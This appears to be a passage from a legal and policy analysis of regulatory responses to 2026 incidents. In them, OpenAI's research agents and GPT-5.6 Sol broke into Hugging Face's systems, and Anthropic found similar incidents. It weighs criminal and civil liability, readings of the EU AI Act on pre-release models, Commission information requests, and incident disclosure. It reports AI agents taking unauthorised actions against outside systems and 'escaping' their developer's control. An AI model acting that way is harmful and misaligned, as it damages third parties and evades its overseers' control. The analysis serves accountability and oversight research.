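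A company's duty to follow its published framework is only as clear as the framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected that interpretation but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous". The EU's Code also relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves, so one vague framework can weaken both SB 53 and the Code.

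#### Ordinary national law

Ordinary law was the first official layer used. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone there knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company did not need a special law on AI to do this.

Criminal law fits the case badly, though. Computer crime laws usually require someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Civil law is more promising, because a victim can argue that a company was careless without proving that it meant harm. By mid-October there was a lawsuit connected with the break-in, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI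 and Anthropic* (2026) lists it among related events.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would probably not have helped Hugging Face. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it compensates only individuals. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares interviewed, also notes that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether a developer should be able to use that defence without showing what it did to prevent the escape.

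American lawmakers had few existing powers to use. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of both parties proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026). Two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, later said the company had refused to answer.

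### Whether the AI Act covers a model before release

Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The dispute is about tests a company runs before a model reaches the market, or on a model it never intends to sell.

| Provision | Reading that leaves internal tests out | Reading that includes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions | The tests took place inside the company, and an accidental escape is not a planned real-world test | The exclusion does not help a company whose model was already on sale, and it should not cover agents that acted on real systems |
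| **Article 3(63)** leaves models used for research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model | A model that its developer never sells never becomes subject to the duties | The exception ends when a model reaches the market, and the provider must then answer for how it managed risks during development |
| **Article 55(1)(b)** requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the development, sale or use of a model | The duty binds only providers of models that are on the market | The word "development" would mean little if the duty began only at release |

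The Commission supports the broader reading. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The non-binding recitals 110 and 114 also refer to the model's entire lifecycle. Gori, by contrast, describes the Act as product legislation and says that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that is still being tested.

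The answer may differ between models. The narrower reading is strongest for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI says it never intended to release that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is a harder case for the company. OpenAI's first statement contrasted it with a "pre-release model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. If a model was on the EU market when the test took place, the exclusion for testing before release does not cover that test. The same question arises for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

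Under either reading, the Commission has to connect the risk to the EU, because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the European market. It therefore matters whether the agents reached any European organisations.

Both readings have awkward consequences. If the Act doesn't cover internal models, a developer can avoid its strictest duties by not releasing its most dangerous model, even though that model can still attack other people's systems. If the Act does cover them, European regulators could supervise research in California on a model that nobody in Europe can buy. The Commission's usual remedies would also have little effect, since it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. OpenAI had already deactivated its research model by late July.

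Some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the EU should amend the Act to cover testing, according to MLex (2026). A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place". Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist but thinks the AI Office needs more resources and political support to use them.

#### The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

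The Commission sent its first general requests for information in late August. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel that they included questions about whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (Constantin, 2026) describes separate requests to the two companies about the summer incidents. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and asked for more detail in November.

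*EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (The Next Web, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. They said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would test the broader reading. The Commission said publicly in early December that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. More than four months after the companies' disclosures, it had not announced a formal investigation into either company.

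### Who noticed the incidents

Hugging Face caught the attack on its own systems, Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and independent researchers documented the activity on the German wiki. No regulator discovered the break-ins. The official layers began to work only after a victim, a company or an outsider provided the facts, much as in the invented case, where every layer depends on disclosure. These examples cannot show how many incidents remain unknown, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

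The layers did help one another once the facts were out. OpenAI's announcement followed Hugging Face's and led to Anthropic's review. The two members of Congress could not make OpenAI answer their questions, but the Commission received a report on the wiki and could legally demand more information. Together the layers achieved more than any one would have alone, which supports the case for layering after disclosure.

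METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. That would address the shared gap only if the researchers could see records that a company would rather withhold. In July, METR needed an invitation to enter OpenAI's offices. Under the Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model, but a developer that accepts the narrower reading will say that this power does not cover models it has never released.
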